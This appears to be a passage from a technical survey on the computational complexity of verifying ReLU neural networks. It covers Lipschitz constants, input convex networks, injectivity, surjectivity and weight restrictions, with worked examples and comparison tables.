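An approximate containment test can verify some networks. If it shows that Z⁻ contains Z⁺, with or without first enlarging Z⁺ by the approximation factor, the network's output is never positive. But the test can't estimate how large a positive output gets, because with both centres moved to the origin, r is the largest value of the ratio h_Z⁺(x)/h_Z⁻(x), while the network computes the difference h_Z⁺(x) − h_Z⁻(x).

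In the clique network for the graph with six nodes, the two zonotopes have the same centre after the biases are removed. Measured from that centre, the support functions at the input (1, 4, 13, 1) are 110 for Z⁺ and 109 for Z⁻. The output is 1, and r = 110/109, or about 1.009. For the graph without a clique, the output is never positive and r = 1. An algorithm that estimates r to within 1% can therefore give the same answer for both graphs. But an algorithm that approximates the network's maximum over a box to within any fixed factor must distinguish a maximum of 0 from one of at least 1, and that task is W[1]-hard.

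The same difference explains why approximating r well can be FPT in d although deciding exact containment is not, unless FPT = W[1]. Eisenbrand and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds r to within a factor of 1 − ε in about (1 + 2/ε)^d·n steps, times a polynomial in d. For fixed ε, the exponent of n doesn't depend on d. But the clique network for a graph with v nodes has a ridge for each of up to about v² edges, and the node numbers can be as large as v³. The support functions can therefore reach about v⁵ while the output is only 1, so ε may have to be as small as about 1/v⁵ to detect a clique. The running time then grows like v^(5d), so its exponent depends on d.

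## How hard is it to compute a network's Lipschitz constant?

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Computing it is about as hard as verification. The problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d for networks with one hidden layer, and with two or more hidden layers, even computing a rough estimate is W[1]-hard. The problem is easier for networks that compute convex functions, but only for some norms on the input.

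### What the constant guarantees

If K is the Lipschitz constant of f, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ K·‖x − x₀‖ for all inputs x and x₀. Suppose f is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score, with f(x₀) = 3 and K = 6. Then f stays positive at every input less than ½ away from x₀, so no change that small can make the rival label outscore the correct one. The same K works for every x₀, whereas verification has to be repeated for each new input.

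The Lipschitz bound can be much larger than the actual change in output. The tent function has K = 1 because its steepest slopes are 1 and −1. Near x = −10 its output is constant, but K only guarantees that the output changes by no more than the distance moved. So a large constant doesn't show that a network is fragile at a particular input, although a small one does prove robustness.

The constant depends on how we measure distance. For p ≥ 1, the Lₚ norm of a vector x is

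‖x‖ₚ = (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p),

and the L∞ norm is the largest |xᵢ|. The L₂ norm is ordinary length. The L∞ norm suits an attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε, and the L₁ norm suits one with a limited total budget. The Lₚ constant is the Lipschitz constant for distances in the Lₚ norm.

### The steepest region

Inside a linear region, f(x) = a·x + b, where a is the gradient. A step h changes the output by a·h. If the step has L₁ norm 1, the output changes most when the whole step is in the input whose entry in a has the largest absolute value, so the largest possible change is the L∞ norm of a. If the step has L∞ norm 1, every input can change by 1, so the largest change is the sum of the absolute values in a, which is its L₁ norm. In general, if the step has L_p norm 1, the largest change is ‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L_q norm is called the dual of the L_p norm, and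 the L₂ norm is its own dual.

Moving across several regions cannot change the output more per unit of distance than moving within a single region can. The line segment between two inputs passes through finitely many regions, and on each piece the output changes by at most the piece's length times the largest dual norm of any gradient. Summing over the pieces, the total change is at most the distance between the inputs times that same norm. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest dual norm of a gradient over all linear regions.

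For example, the network

f(x) = max(0, 5x₁) + max(0, 3x₂ − 2x₁)

has four regions, one for each combination of active neurons.

| Active neurons | Gradient | L∞ norm | L₂ norm | L₁ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| second | (−2, 3) | 3 | 3.61 | 5 |
| both | (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 6 |

The L₁ and L₂ constants are both 5, and the L∞ constant is 6. The steepest region depends on the norm.

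Region enumeration stores the gradient of every region, so it can compute the Lipschitz constant in n^(Ld)·poly(N) time. It must discard regions without an interior, although keeping them would be harmless in verification. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) outputs x, so its constant is 1. Both pre-activations are at least 0 only at x = 0, and treating both neurons as active there would give a slope of 2.

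### Tilting the clique network

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the L₂ constant is NP-hard for one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended this to every p and showed that the problem is also W[1]-hard in d. They start from the clique network, which has a tent for every node and a ridge for every edge. Let T = k + C(k, 2), the number of colours plus the number of pairs of colours. A total of T tents and ridges can be positive at the same input only if the graph has a multicoloured clique.

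The Lipschitz constant of the clique network itself can't be used to detect a clique, because the network's tents and ridges slope in different directions. For example, the L₁ constant depends only on the largest entry of a gradient. The entry for one colour reaches its maximum if a node of that colour has a neighbour in every other colour, even if those neighbours are not joined to one another.

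To make all the slopes add up in one entry, Froese and colleagues introduce a further input y and tilt the network:

h(x, y) = f(x₁ + Ty, …, x_k + Ty).

Increasing y now changes every argument of f at once. On its rising side, a tent has slope 8 in its one argument, so it adds 8T to the gradient's entry for y. A ridge has slope 4 in each of two arguments, so it also adds 8T.

Suppose the graph has a clique whose nodes are numbered ω₁, …, ω_k. At y = 0 and x_c = ω_c − 1/16, all T tents and ridges are on their rising side. The entry for y is then 8T², so the constant is at least 8T² for every p.

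If there is no clique, at most T − 1 tents and ridges are above 0 in any region. Each contributes a vector whose dual norm is at most 8T + 8, so the constant is at most

(T − 1)(8T + 8) = 8T² − 8.

In the example with six nodes and three colours, T = 6. The graph with a clique gives an L₁ constant of 288 and an L∞ constant of 336. The graph without one gives 240 and 280.

The tilted network has k + 1 inputs, so under the ETH or the clique hypothesis, the exponent of N must again grow at least linearly with d. A similar construction from Boolean formulas shows that the problem is W[L]-hard for networks with L hidden layers.

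### Estimates instead of exact values

We can turn the question of whether a network g with one hidden layer is ever positive into a question about the Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers. We add a second hidden layer with a single neuron that computes max(0, g). If g is never positive, the new network always outputs 0, so its constant is 0. If g is positive somewhere, the new network's output is positive there but 0 far from the node numbers, where g is negative, so its constant is positive. As with a network's maximum, an estimate within any fixed factor would distinguish the two cases.

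Approximation within any factor is therefore W[1]-hard for two hidden layers and W[L]-hard for L + 1 hidden layers. If the depth is not fixed, approximation is NP-hard even for networks with one input. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that approximating the L₁ and L∞ constants is NP-hard for two hidden layers, but their result covers only factors up to about N.

This argument fails for one hidden layer, where an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the output is constant. But the tilted clique network still shows that very accurate estimates are hard to compute. Its Lipschitz constant differs by a relative amount of at least 1/T² between graphs with and without a k-clique, and T depends only on k. An algorithm that estimated the constant to within a factor of 1 + ε in time g(d, 1/ε)·poly(N) could find cliques in FPT time by using ε = 1/(3T²), so no such algorithm exists unless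 FPT = W[1]. The reduction does not exclude an FPT algorithm whose estimate is always within a factor of 2.

### Convex networks

A network is input convex if all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Its output is then a convex function of the input, because sums and maxima of convex functions are convex. Engineers use such networks in optimal control and other areas. The hardness proof above doesn't apply to them, since tents and ridges need negative output weights.

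Removing the biases of a convex network does not change its Lipschitz constant. Along any line, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the function is steepest far from the origin, where the biases have almost no effect. For other networks, removing the biases can change the constant. The tent, for example, has K = 1, but without biases it becomes max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x), which is always 0.

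Let f₀ be the convex network without biases. It is the support function of a polytope, and its gradients are the polytope's vertices. The Lₚ Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest L_q norm of a point in the polytope. Equivalently, it is the largest value of f₀ on the Lₚ unit ball, ‖x‖ₚ ≤ 1. The shape of this ball determines how hard the problem is.

For p = 1, the ball has 2d corners, each with a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. A convex function takes its maximum over a polytope at a corner, so only these 2d inputs matter. For p = ∞, the ball is a cube whose 2^d corners have entries of 1 or −1. In the example above, f has no biases, so f₀ = f:

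| Norm | Corners of the unit ball | Values of f₀ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 5, 2, 3, 0 | 5 |
| L∞ | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 6, 5, 5, 0 | 6 |

Froese and colleagues instead solve one linear program per corner, 2d for the L₁ constant and 2^d for the L∞ constant. Each program maximizes a linear function over the polytope. Hertrich and Loho's 2024 work implies that this polytope is the projection of one with a short description, even if the network is deep and the polytope has exponentially many vertices. The optimum of each program is the value of f₀ at its corner, so evaluating f₀ there gives the same answer.

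For convex networks of any depth, computing the L₁ Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time, and computing the L∞ constant is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the input dimension d. The L∞ computation takes about 2^d evaluations, which is about a million for 20 inputs but infeasible for 784 pixels. A polynomial-time algorithm for the L∞ constant is unlikely because the problem is NP-hard when d is unbounded.

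For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, the unit ball has no corners to check, and the maximum of f₀ may lie anywhere on its surface.

### The longest sum of vectors

For a convex network with one hidden layer, the polytope is a zonotope generated by the n weight vectors, and every vertex is the sum of some of them. The L₂ constant is therefore the length of the longest sum that can be formed from any subset of these vectors. Researchers had studied this longest vector sum problem for its uses in clustering and signal processing before anyone connected it to neural networks.

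If we knew the direction c of the longest sum, we could find the sum by adding every vector w with c·w > 0. Since we don't know c, exact algorithms go through all vertices in n^(d−1)·poly(N) time, as for zonotope containment. *Open Problem*, the 2025 note that also posed the positivity question, asked whether an FPT algorithm exists.

Three papers from August 2026 independently show that computing the Lipschitz constant of an input convex network is W[1]-hard. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove this for the L₂ norm. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove it for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. Das et al. report that Cao, Qi and Wang cover the same range of p, for the p-th power of the norm. The table compares the reductions, where k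 is the size of the clique or of the pattern graph.

| Paper | Norms | Reduction from | Dimension d | Running time ruled out under the ETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | L₂ | finding a pattern graph in a larger graph | 11k + 1 | ρ(d)·N^o(d/log d) |
| Cao, Qi and Wang | 1 < p < ∞ | multicoloured clique | 2k + 1 | ρ(d)·N^o(d) |
| Das and colleagues | 1 < p < ∞ | multicoloured clique | 2k for p = 2, otherwise 4k | ρ(d)·N^o(d) |

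If the ETH is false, the clique hypothesis still supports the two bounds from clique, but the bound with d/log d loses its support.

### Choosing nodes on a circle

The clique network represented a node by a whole number. With only positive output weights, no neuron can subtract anything to make a peak at that number. As Das and colleagues point out, all the new proofs instead use points on a circle. Node a gets the point

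u_a = ((1 − a²)/(1 + a²), 2a/(1 + a²)),

which always has length 1. For a = 1, 2 and 3, the points are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Together with their negatives, they are the corners of a polygon that is symmetric about the origin, and every such polygon is a zonotope. Only the corners reach the circle, so looking for the longest vector in the polygon amounts to choosing a node.

Das and colleagues use one such polygon for each of the k colours, with two coordinates per colour. They look for a unit vector y that maximises the support function. Certain unit vectors encode a choice of one node per colour. If y is at distance D from the nearest of these, the polygons contribute 1 − D²/2, so their contribution falls as y moves away from a valid choice of nodes.

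The network must also give higher values to pairs of nodes joined by an edge. To achieve this, Das and colleagues prove a result about zonotopes centred at the origin. Given finitely many directions of equal length, no two of them parallel, and a desired number b for each, there is a small δ > 0 and such a zonotope whose support function is 1 + δb in each direction. The proof starts from a zonotope close to a ball, whose support function is nearly the same in all directions. Slight changes to its generators can then raise some values and not others. A linear program finds the generators.

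For each pair of colours, they set b = 1 if the two nodes are joined and b = 0 otherwise. They multiply the resulting functions by a small number η and add them to the polygons' contribution. If the graph has no clique, every valid choice of nodes loses a bonus of at least ηδ, where δ is now the smallest bonus for any pair of colours. Moving y a distance D away from a valid choice could recover at most ηΛD, where Λ limits how fast the edge functions change, but it also subtracts D²/2. The net gain ηΛD − D²/2 is at most η²Λ²/2. If η is small enough, this is less than half the lost bonus, so the maximum is still lower than it would be with a clique.

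### From length to other norms

A short trick carries the result from p = 2 to other values of p. Das and colleagues replace each generator w by the generator (εw, −εw), which has twice as many coordinates, and add one generator whose entries are all 1. If x is a point of the old zonotope, then each entry t of x appears in the new one as 1 + εt and 1 − εt. For small ε,

(1 + εt)^p + (1 − εt)^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)ε²t².

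For p = 3 this is exact, with 6ε²t² as the last term. Summing over the entries of x gives a constant plus a multiple of x's squared length, so maximizing the Lₚ norm of the new vectors also finds the longest original vector. At p = 1 the factor p(p − 1) is 0, so the trick gives no information about x, which is consistent with L₁ norm maximization being FPT in d.

### Matching choices by their labels

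Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana start from a different problem. Each instance consists of a small pattern graph, in which every node has three neighbours, and a large graph whose nodes are divided into one group per pattern node. The problem is to decide whether we can choose one node from each group so that two chosen nodes are joined whenever their groups' pattern nodes are joined.

The zonotope has a separate polygon for each node and each edge of the pattern. Choosing a corner of a polygon selects a node for that pattern node or an edge for that pattern edge. Every corner also has a label, stored in extra coordinates that are added before the generators are computed, so choosing the corner adds its label to the sum. Each label is a point on the unit circle. Where a chosen node should be an endpoint of a chosen edge, their labels use the same two coordinates and are therefore added together.

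If both labels are (0, 1), their sum is (0, 2), with squared length 4. If they are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), the sum is (−0.6, 1.8), with squared length 3.6. The total length therefore reaches its maximum only if all choices agree.

This construction uses more dimensions but gives explicit generators, each with at most nine nonzero entries, which can all be whole numbers. The relative gap in squared length between yes and no instances shrinks only polynomially with the size of the graph, so no scheme can estimate the constant to within a factor of 1 + ε in time g(d)·poly(N, 1/ε) unless FPT = W[1]. In the proof by Das and colleagues, the gap might be exponentially small.

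AI systems had a large part in these results. Das and colleagues mention a fourth proof, for the L₂ norm, that an automated AI pipeline produced in July 2026. They say language models found first versions of the team's own reductions in May, with fairly basic prompts. Those versions had gaps, and the researchers had to extract the general statement about support functions from the calculations.

### Three approximation algorithms

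Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is W[1]-hard, but Froese and colleagues describe three FPT algorithms that approximate it to within a fixed percentage for convex networks with one hidden layer.

Shenmaier's 2018 algorithm uses random sampling and works for every norm. It comes within a factor of 1 − ε of the maximum in (1 + 2/ε)^d·poly(d, n) time, with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Running it ten times and keeping the largest result raises that probability to more than 99.99%.

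Froese and colleagues first use a method by Cohen and Peng to replace the n generators with O(d log d/ε²) new ones. When the original and new zonotopes have the same centre, enlarging either one by a factor of 1 + ε makes it contain the other. The algorithm then goes through all vertices of the simpler zonotope. *Linear-size $\ell_1$ sparsifiers* (2026) proves that O(d/ε²) generators are enough, but its method for finding them takes about 2^n steps, which is enough time to try every subset of the original vectors and find the longest sum exactly.

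Cao, Qi and Wang give a deterministic algorithm whose running time is ρ(d)·ε^(−(d−1)/2) times a polynomial in N and log(1/ε). We can get the same dependence on ε by replacing the round unit ball with a polytope and evaluating f₀ at each corner. If the polytope lies inside the ball and contains a copy of the ball shrunk by a factor of 1 − ε, the largest value at a corner is at least 1 − ε times the Lipschitz constant. For d = 2 and the L₂ norm, a regular polygon with seven corners is enough for ε = 0.1, and one with 71 corners is enough for ε = 0.001. Dividing ε by 100 therefore multiplies the number of corners by about 10, which matches the factor of ε^(−1/2) for d = 2. This method also works for deeper convex networks.

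The next table compares the main factors in the three running times for d = 5 and ε = 0.1. It omits constants, the polynomial factors and the function ρ(d), which may be large, so the numbers are not actual step counts. The logarithm is natural.

| Algorithm | Main factor | d = 5, ε = 0.1 | If ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | (1 + 2/ε)^d | 4.1 million | 28 times as large |
| Fewer generators | (d log d/ε²)^(d−1) | 4.2 · 10^11 | 256 times as large |
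| Deterministic | ε^(−(d−1)/2) | 100 | 4 times as large |

Going through the vertices of the original zonotope has a main factor of n^4 for d = 5, which is 10^8 for 100 neurons. By the same rough count, reducing the generators only reduces the work for more than about 800 neurons. Froese and colleagues acknowledge their worst-case bound is worse than Shenmaier's, but suggest their algorithm might be faster in practice.

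Cao, Qi and Wang also show that, under the ETH, no algorithm's running time can depend on the accuracy ε only as (1/ε)^o(d), so the exponent (d − 1)/2 is optimal up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.1, the main factor in their algorithm's running time grows from 100 for networks with five inputs to about 3 · 10^24 for networks with fifty.

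## Which other questions about a network are easier than verification?

Some yes-or-no questions about a ReLU network have much faster algorithms than verification, at least if the network is shallow. The main example is injectivity, the property that no two inputs give the same output. For a single layer of ReLUs, deciding injectivity is FPT in the number of inputs d, whereas deciding positivity is W[1]-hard. Testing whether a network with one hidden layer is zero everywhere, or convex, takes polynomial time. With two hidden layers, testing for injectivity, being zero everywhere, or convexity is W[1]-hard.

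Injectivity matters when someone needs to recover an input from an output, as in inverse problems and some generative models.

### When a layer is injective

A ReLU layer with m neurons maps an input x to the m numbers max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). According to a criterion that Puthawala and colleagues published in 2022, the layer is injective exactly when, in every cell of the neurons' hyperplane arrangement, the weight vectors of the active neurons span the d-dimensional input space. Froese and colleagues built their 2024 algorithm on this criterion.

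To see why, suppose the active vectors in some cell don't span the space. Then some direction is perpendicular to all of them. A small step in that direction changes no active neuron and leaves the others at 0, so two inputs have the same output.

Conversely, suppose two different inputs x and y have the same output. A neuron that is positive at both has the same pre-activation at both, so its pre-activation is constant on the line segment between them. A neuron that is 0 at both has a pre-activation of at most 0 along the segment, and if its pre-activation is 0 at the midpoint, it is 0 along the whole segment. In any cell that touches the midpoint, every active vector is therefore perpendicular to x − y, so the active vectors don't span the space.

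The criterion also implies that an injective layer has at least 2d neurons. Far from the origin, where the biases no longer matter, a neuron that is active in one direction is inactive in the opposite direction, and each direction requires d active neurons.

Checking the criterion cell by cell takes m^d·poly(N) time, which has the same form as region enumeration for positivity.

### A search with at most d levels

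The 2024 algorithm searches for a cell whose active vectors don't span the space. It keeps a set C of neurons assumed to be active, and the polyhedron R of inputs where every neuron in C has a pre-activation of at least 0. Initially, C is empty and R is the whole input space.

1. If R is empty or the vectors in C span the space, abandon this branch.
2. Ignore every other neuron whose vector lies in the span of C, since activating it wouldn't raise the rank.
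3. Solve a linear program to look for an input in R at which all remaining neurons are inactive. If there is one, the active vectors there all lie in the span of C, so the layer is not injective.
4. Otherwise, every input in R has at least one remaining neuron with a pre-activation of at least 0. Find at most d + 1 neurons for which this is still true, and add each of them to C in turn, in a separate branch.

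Step 4 relies on Helly's theorem: if finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them also have no point in common. Here each set is the part of R where one remaining neuron is inactive. Linear programming duality finds these neurons in polynomial time.

Each neuron added in step 4 lies outside the span of C, so every branching raises the rank by one, and a path in the search tree has at most d branchings. The tree therefore has at most (d + 1)^d leaves, and the running time is (d + 1)^d·poly(N). With five inputs, there are at most 7,776 leaves, no matter how many neurons the layer has, while a layer of 100 neurons can have over 79 million cells. Froese and colleagues describe the algorithm for layers without biases, but Helly's theorem holds for all convex sets, so the same steps work with biases.

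For an example with d = 2, take a layer of five neurons without biases.

| Neuron | Weight vector | Active where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | x₁ > 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | x₂ > 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | x₁ + x₂ < 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | x₁ > x₂ |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | x₁ < x₂ |

The first three neurons can't all have negative pre-activations, because two negative numbers can't have a positive sum, so the search can branch on these three. Suppose it adds neuron 1. The other four vectors lie outside the span of (1, 0), and neurons 4 and 5 can't both have negative pre-activations, so the search branches on those two. Adding either one raises the rank to 2, which ends the branch. Starting with neuron 2 or 3 leads to the same result. After six leaves the search has found no counterexample, so the layer is injective.

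With neuron 5 removed, the branch for neuron 1 still finds nothing, but in the branch for neuron 2 the linear program finds the input (−1, 2), where neurons 1, 3 and 4 are all inactive. The layer outputs (0, 2, 0, 0) both there and at (−1.5, 2).

### Why the search fails for positivity

Step 2 has no counterpart for positivity. Injectivity depends only on the span of the active vectors, so the search can skip a neuron once its vector lies in that span. Positivity depends on the network's output, which is a weighted sum of all its neurons, and each active neuron changes that sum even if its vector is already in the span.

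In the clique network, all the tents for one colour read the same input, so their neurons have parallel weight vectors. Once one of these neurons is in C, the search for injectivity discards the others. A search for a positive output has to keep them because they determine which node the input selects, so after d branchings it may still have almost every neuron left to decide. Helly's theorem would again limit the number of branches at each step, but the search could take more than d steps.

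### A lower bound for injectivity

If the number of inputs is not fixed, deciding injectivity is coNP-complete. Froese and colleagues also show that, under the ETH, no algorithm decides it in time 2^o(m+d).

The last step of their reduction turns a directed graph into a layer. Each node i gets a number xᵢ, with the last node fixed at 0, and each arc from i to j gets the neuron max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). A neuron is active when its arc runs from a higher number to a lower one. The weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space exactly when their arcs, ignoring direction, connect all the nodes. The layer is therefore injective exactly when the active arcs connect all the nodes for every choice of numbers.

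For example, in a graph with three nodes and arcs 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1, the numbers −2, −1 and 0 activate only the arc 3→1, so node 2 has no active arc. The layer is not injective, because it gives the output (0, 0, 2) at both (−2, −1) and (−2, −1.5).

The earlier steps start from not-all-equal 3-SAT, a variant of 3-SAT in which every clause needs both a true and a false literal. Each step enlarges the instance by at most a constant factor, so a 2^o(m+d) algorithm would contradict the ETH. The bound also rules out a running time of 2^o(d)·poly(N). Since (d + 1)^d equals 2^(d·log₂(d + 1)), the algorithm's exponent is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, and Froese and colleagues ask whether that factor is necessary.

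This bound does not come from clique, so the clique hypothesis can't support it if the ETH is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. The hypothesis is that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm decides satisfiability for every AND of clauses of total length s in time 2^(s^(1−ε)). The new 3-SAT algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent for v variables is about v·log log v/√(log v), which exceeds v^(1−ε) for every ε > 0 when v is large enough.

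Brunner and colleagues prove that, under this hypothesis, a linear-size reduction from 3-SAT still gives a lower bound, though a slightly weaker one than before. For injectivity, this means that no algorithm runs in time 2^((m+d)^0.99). The 2^o(m) bound for verification with m hidden neurons weakens in the same way. The hypothesis is too weak to rule out improvements by logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it can't settle whether (d + 1)^d is optimal.

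### Testing for zero and for convexity

Two networks compute the same function exactly when their difference is zero everywhere. If both have one hidden layer, their difference is also a network with one hidden layer, and we can test in polynomial time whether it is zero everywhere, for any number of inputs.

The test groups the neurons by their hyperplanes. If two neurons have the same hyperplane, their pre-activations are multiples of each other. Since max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z, we can merge all the neurons on a hyperplane into a single term c·max(0, z) plus an affine function. The network then has the form

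f(x) = c₁·max(0, z₁) + … + c_r·max(0, z_r) + (an affine function),

where z₁, …, z_r belong to different hyperplanes. At a point that lies on only one of these hyperplanes, no other term bends, so nothing can cancel the bend of size c. The network is therefore zero everywhere exactly when every c and the affine function are 0. Froese and colleagues use an argument of this kind for networks without biases.

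We can also use the same form to check whether the network is convex, which it is exactly when every c is at least 0. In that case the network is a sum of convex functions, whereas a negative c makes it bend downwards across the corresponding hyperplane.

The tent function has bends of 1, −2 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so it is neither zero nor convex.

### Surjectivity

A network with one output is surjective if it can output every real number. For networks with one hidden layer, testing surjectivity is as hard as testing positivity, even though surjectivity resembles injectivity.

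Because the network is continuous, it is surjective exactly when its output is unbounded above and below. Removing the biases changes the output by at most a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect surjectivity. Without biases, the output scales with the input, so the network is surjective exactly when it takes both positive and negative values. An extension of the zero test can find an input with a nonzero output in polynomial time. If that output is negative, the remaining question is whether the network is ever positive. If it is positive, we can negate the network and ask the same question. Deciding surjectivity is therefore W[1]-hard in d.

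For networks with one input and unrestricted depth, positivity is NP-hard, but we can decide surjectivity in polynomial time by removing the biases and checking whether the outputs at 1 and −1 have opposite signs. Froese and colleagues (2026) show that with two inputs, surjectivity is also NP-hard at unrestricted depth.

### What a second hidden layer changes

Suppose f has one hidden layer. Adding the neuron max(0, f(x)) as a second hidden layer gives a network that is zero everywhere exactly when f is never positive, as in the proof about Lipschitz estimates. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers is ever nonzero is therefore W[1]-hard. The grouping by hyperplanes that works for one hidden layer can't determine whether the second layer's neuron is ever active.

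Deciding convexity becomes hard in the same way. Let f be the clique network with its output bias, which can be positive only close to the node numbers. Then max(0, f) is either zero everywhere, which makes it convex, or positive in small regions and zero elsewhere, which makes it non-convex.

For injectivity, we add an input t and compute

s(x, t) = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

The new network copies x from its input and outputs the pair (x, s). Two inputs can share an output only if they have the same x, so the network is injective exactly when s never takes the same value twice for a fixed x.

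If f(x) ≤ 0, then s rises with slope 1 up to t = f(x), slope 3 from there to t = 0, and slope 1 afterwards, so it never repeats a value. If f(x) > 0, then s falls with slope −1 between t = 0 and t = f(x), and it equals 0 at both t = 0 and t = 2f(x). If f is the tent, for example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) both give the output (1, 0). The new network is therefore non-injective exactly when f is positive somewhere.

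Froese and colleagues prove that non-injectivity is W[L−1]-hard in d for networks with L ≥ 2 hidden layers. This result also follows from the function s if f has L − 1 hidden layers, because positivity for f is then W[L−1]-hard.

### An output layer is already enough

The FPT algorithm for injectivity works only if the layer outputs each neuron's value separately. If an output layer forms weighted sums of the neurons, injectivity is hard even with one hidden layer. We can show this by changing the clique network so that a clique affects the slope of the network's output instead of its height.

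We again add an input t. For each node with number ω and colour c, the network contains the ramp

max(0, x_c + t − ω + 1/8) − max(0, x_c + t − ω − 1/8),

which rises with slope 1 in t while x_c + t is within 1/8 of ω, and is flat elsewhere. For each edge whose node numbers add up to σ, it contains

½·max(0, x_r + x_l + 2t − σ + 1/4) − ½·max(0, x_r + x_l + 2t − σ − 1/4),

which rises with slope 1 in t while x_r + x_l + 2t is within 1/4 of σ. Let T be the number of colours plus the number of pairs of colours. As with the tents and ridges, T ramps can rise together only if the graph has a multicoloured clique, and more than T never do.

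The network has two outputs, x and the sum of all the ramps minus (T − ½)t. If there is no clique, the second output always falls as t grows, with a slope of at most −½, so the network is injective. If there is a clique, the second output rises with slope ½ at one place and falls far from it on both sides, so it takes some value more than once and the network is not injective.

The next table shows the hardness of each question with parameter d. Each question is in the form whose yes answers have a witness.

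| Question | One hidden layer | L ≥ 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever positive? | W[1]-hard | W[L]-hard |
| Is the network surjective? | W[1]-hard | W[L]-hard |
| Is the output ever nonzero? | polynomial | W[L−1]-hard |
| Is the network non-convex? | polynomial | W[L−1]-hard |
| Do two inputs share an output? | FPT for a ReLU layer alone, W[1]-hard with an output layer | W[L−1]-hard |

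For fixed depth, non-injectivity is still in XP. An algorithm can go through all pairs of linear regions and use linear programs to look for two different inputs, one in each region, with the same output. This takes n^(2Ld)·poly(N) time.

### Testing a single point

Even a question about a single given point can be hard. Ye considers whether a given point is a local minimum of a continuous piecewise affine function of d variables. If the function is written as a maximum of minima of affine functions, deciding this takes N^O(d) time. But deciding whether the point is not a local minimum is W[1]-hard in d, and under the clique hypothesis the exponent must grow at least linearly with d.

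Even when a point is given, whether it is a local minimum can depend on the network's output on every input. If a network f has no biases, its output scales with its input, so the origin is a local minimum of −f exactly when f is never positive.

Ye also studies Clarke stationarity, a weaker condition under which some weighted average of the gradients in the surrounding regions is 0. The tent's peak satisfies it even though the peak is a maximum, because the slopes 1 and −1 average to 0. For this condition, the W[1]-hard problem is to show that the point is stationary. Both hardness results extend to the training losses of some shallow convolutional networks, with the number of trainable weights as the parameter.

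## Which restrictions on the weights make verification easy?

Restricting the signs of the weights can make verification much easier, but making the weights small and sparse does not. If no weight is negative, evaluating the network once gives its exact maximum over a box. If only the first layer may have negative weights, one linear program gives the exact minimum over any polyhedron, but finding the maximum is NP-hard. With one hidden layer and mixed signs, the maximum is easy to find if only a few output weights are positive.

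### Networks without activations

The strongest restriction is to remove the ReLUs, which leaves one linear program for each inequality of Q. If the inputs range over a box, we don't need a linear program. The network computes an affine function a·x + b, which we maximize by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient in a is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

Even this case becomes hard if the weights are uncertain, for example because a memory fault may have changed them. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lets each weight vary within a small interval. Finding a violation is then complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP. The difficulty arises because an uncertain weight multiplies an unknown value from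 the previous layer, and a linear program can't express products of unknowns.

### Monotone networks

If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising an input can never lower the output, whatever the signs of the biases. This is because raising an input cannot lower any pre-activation in the first layer, max(0, z) never falls when z rises, and the same holds in every later layer. As Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) point out in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, such a function takes its extreme values over a box at two opposite corners. The output is largest when every input is at its upper limit and smallest when every input is at its lower limit. For an image with 784 pixels, two evaluations of the network therefore replace a search over 2^784 corners, whatever the network's depth.

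The method also works if raising some inputs can only lower the output. For example, a credit score might rise with income and fall with debt. Replacing debt with its negative makes all the weights nonnegative, so the highest score occurs at the highest income and the lowest debt.

This algorithm requires the input set to be a box, because a general polyhedron may have no point at which all inputs are largest. A polyhedron's constraints can also simulate negative weights. If each input xᵢ between 0 and 1 has a partner xᵢ′, and the polyhedron P includes the constraint xᵢ′ = 1 − xᵢ, then a positive weight on xᵢ′ acts like a negative weight on xᵢ, apart from a constant. Maximizing a monotone network over a polyhedron is therefore at least as hard as maximizing a convex network over a box.

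### Lower bounds for convex networks

An input convex network may have negative weights in its first layer but not in later layers. One linear program finds its minimum over any polyhedron, and for ReLU networks we can derive that program directly. Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) use the convexity of such optimization problems in *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*.

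The program has a variable h for each hidden neuron, with the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, where z is the neuron's pre-activation written in terms of the previous layer's variables. It minimizes the output over all x in P. The network's actual values meet these conditions. Any other values that meet them for the same x are at least as large in every neuron, and since the later weights are nonnegative, they give an output at least as large. The program's minimum therefore equals the network's minimum output over P.

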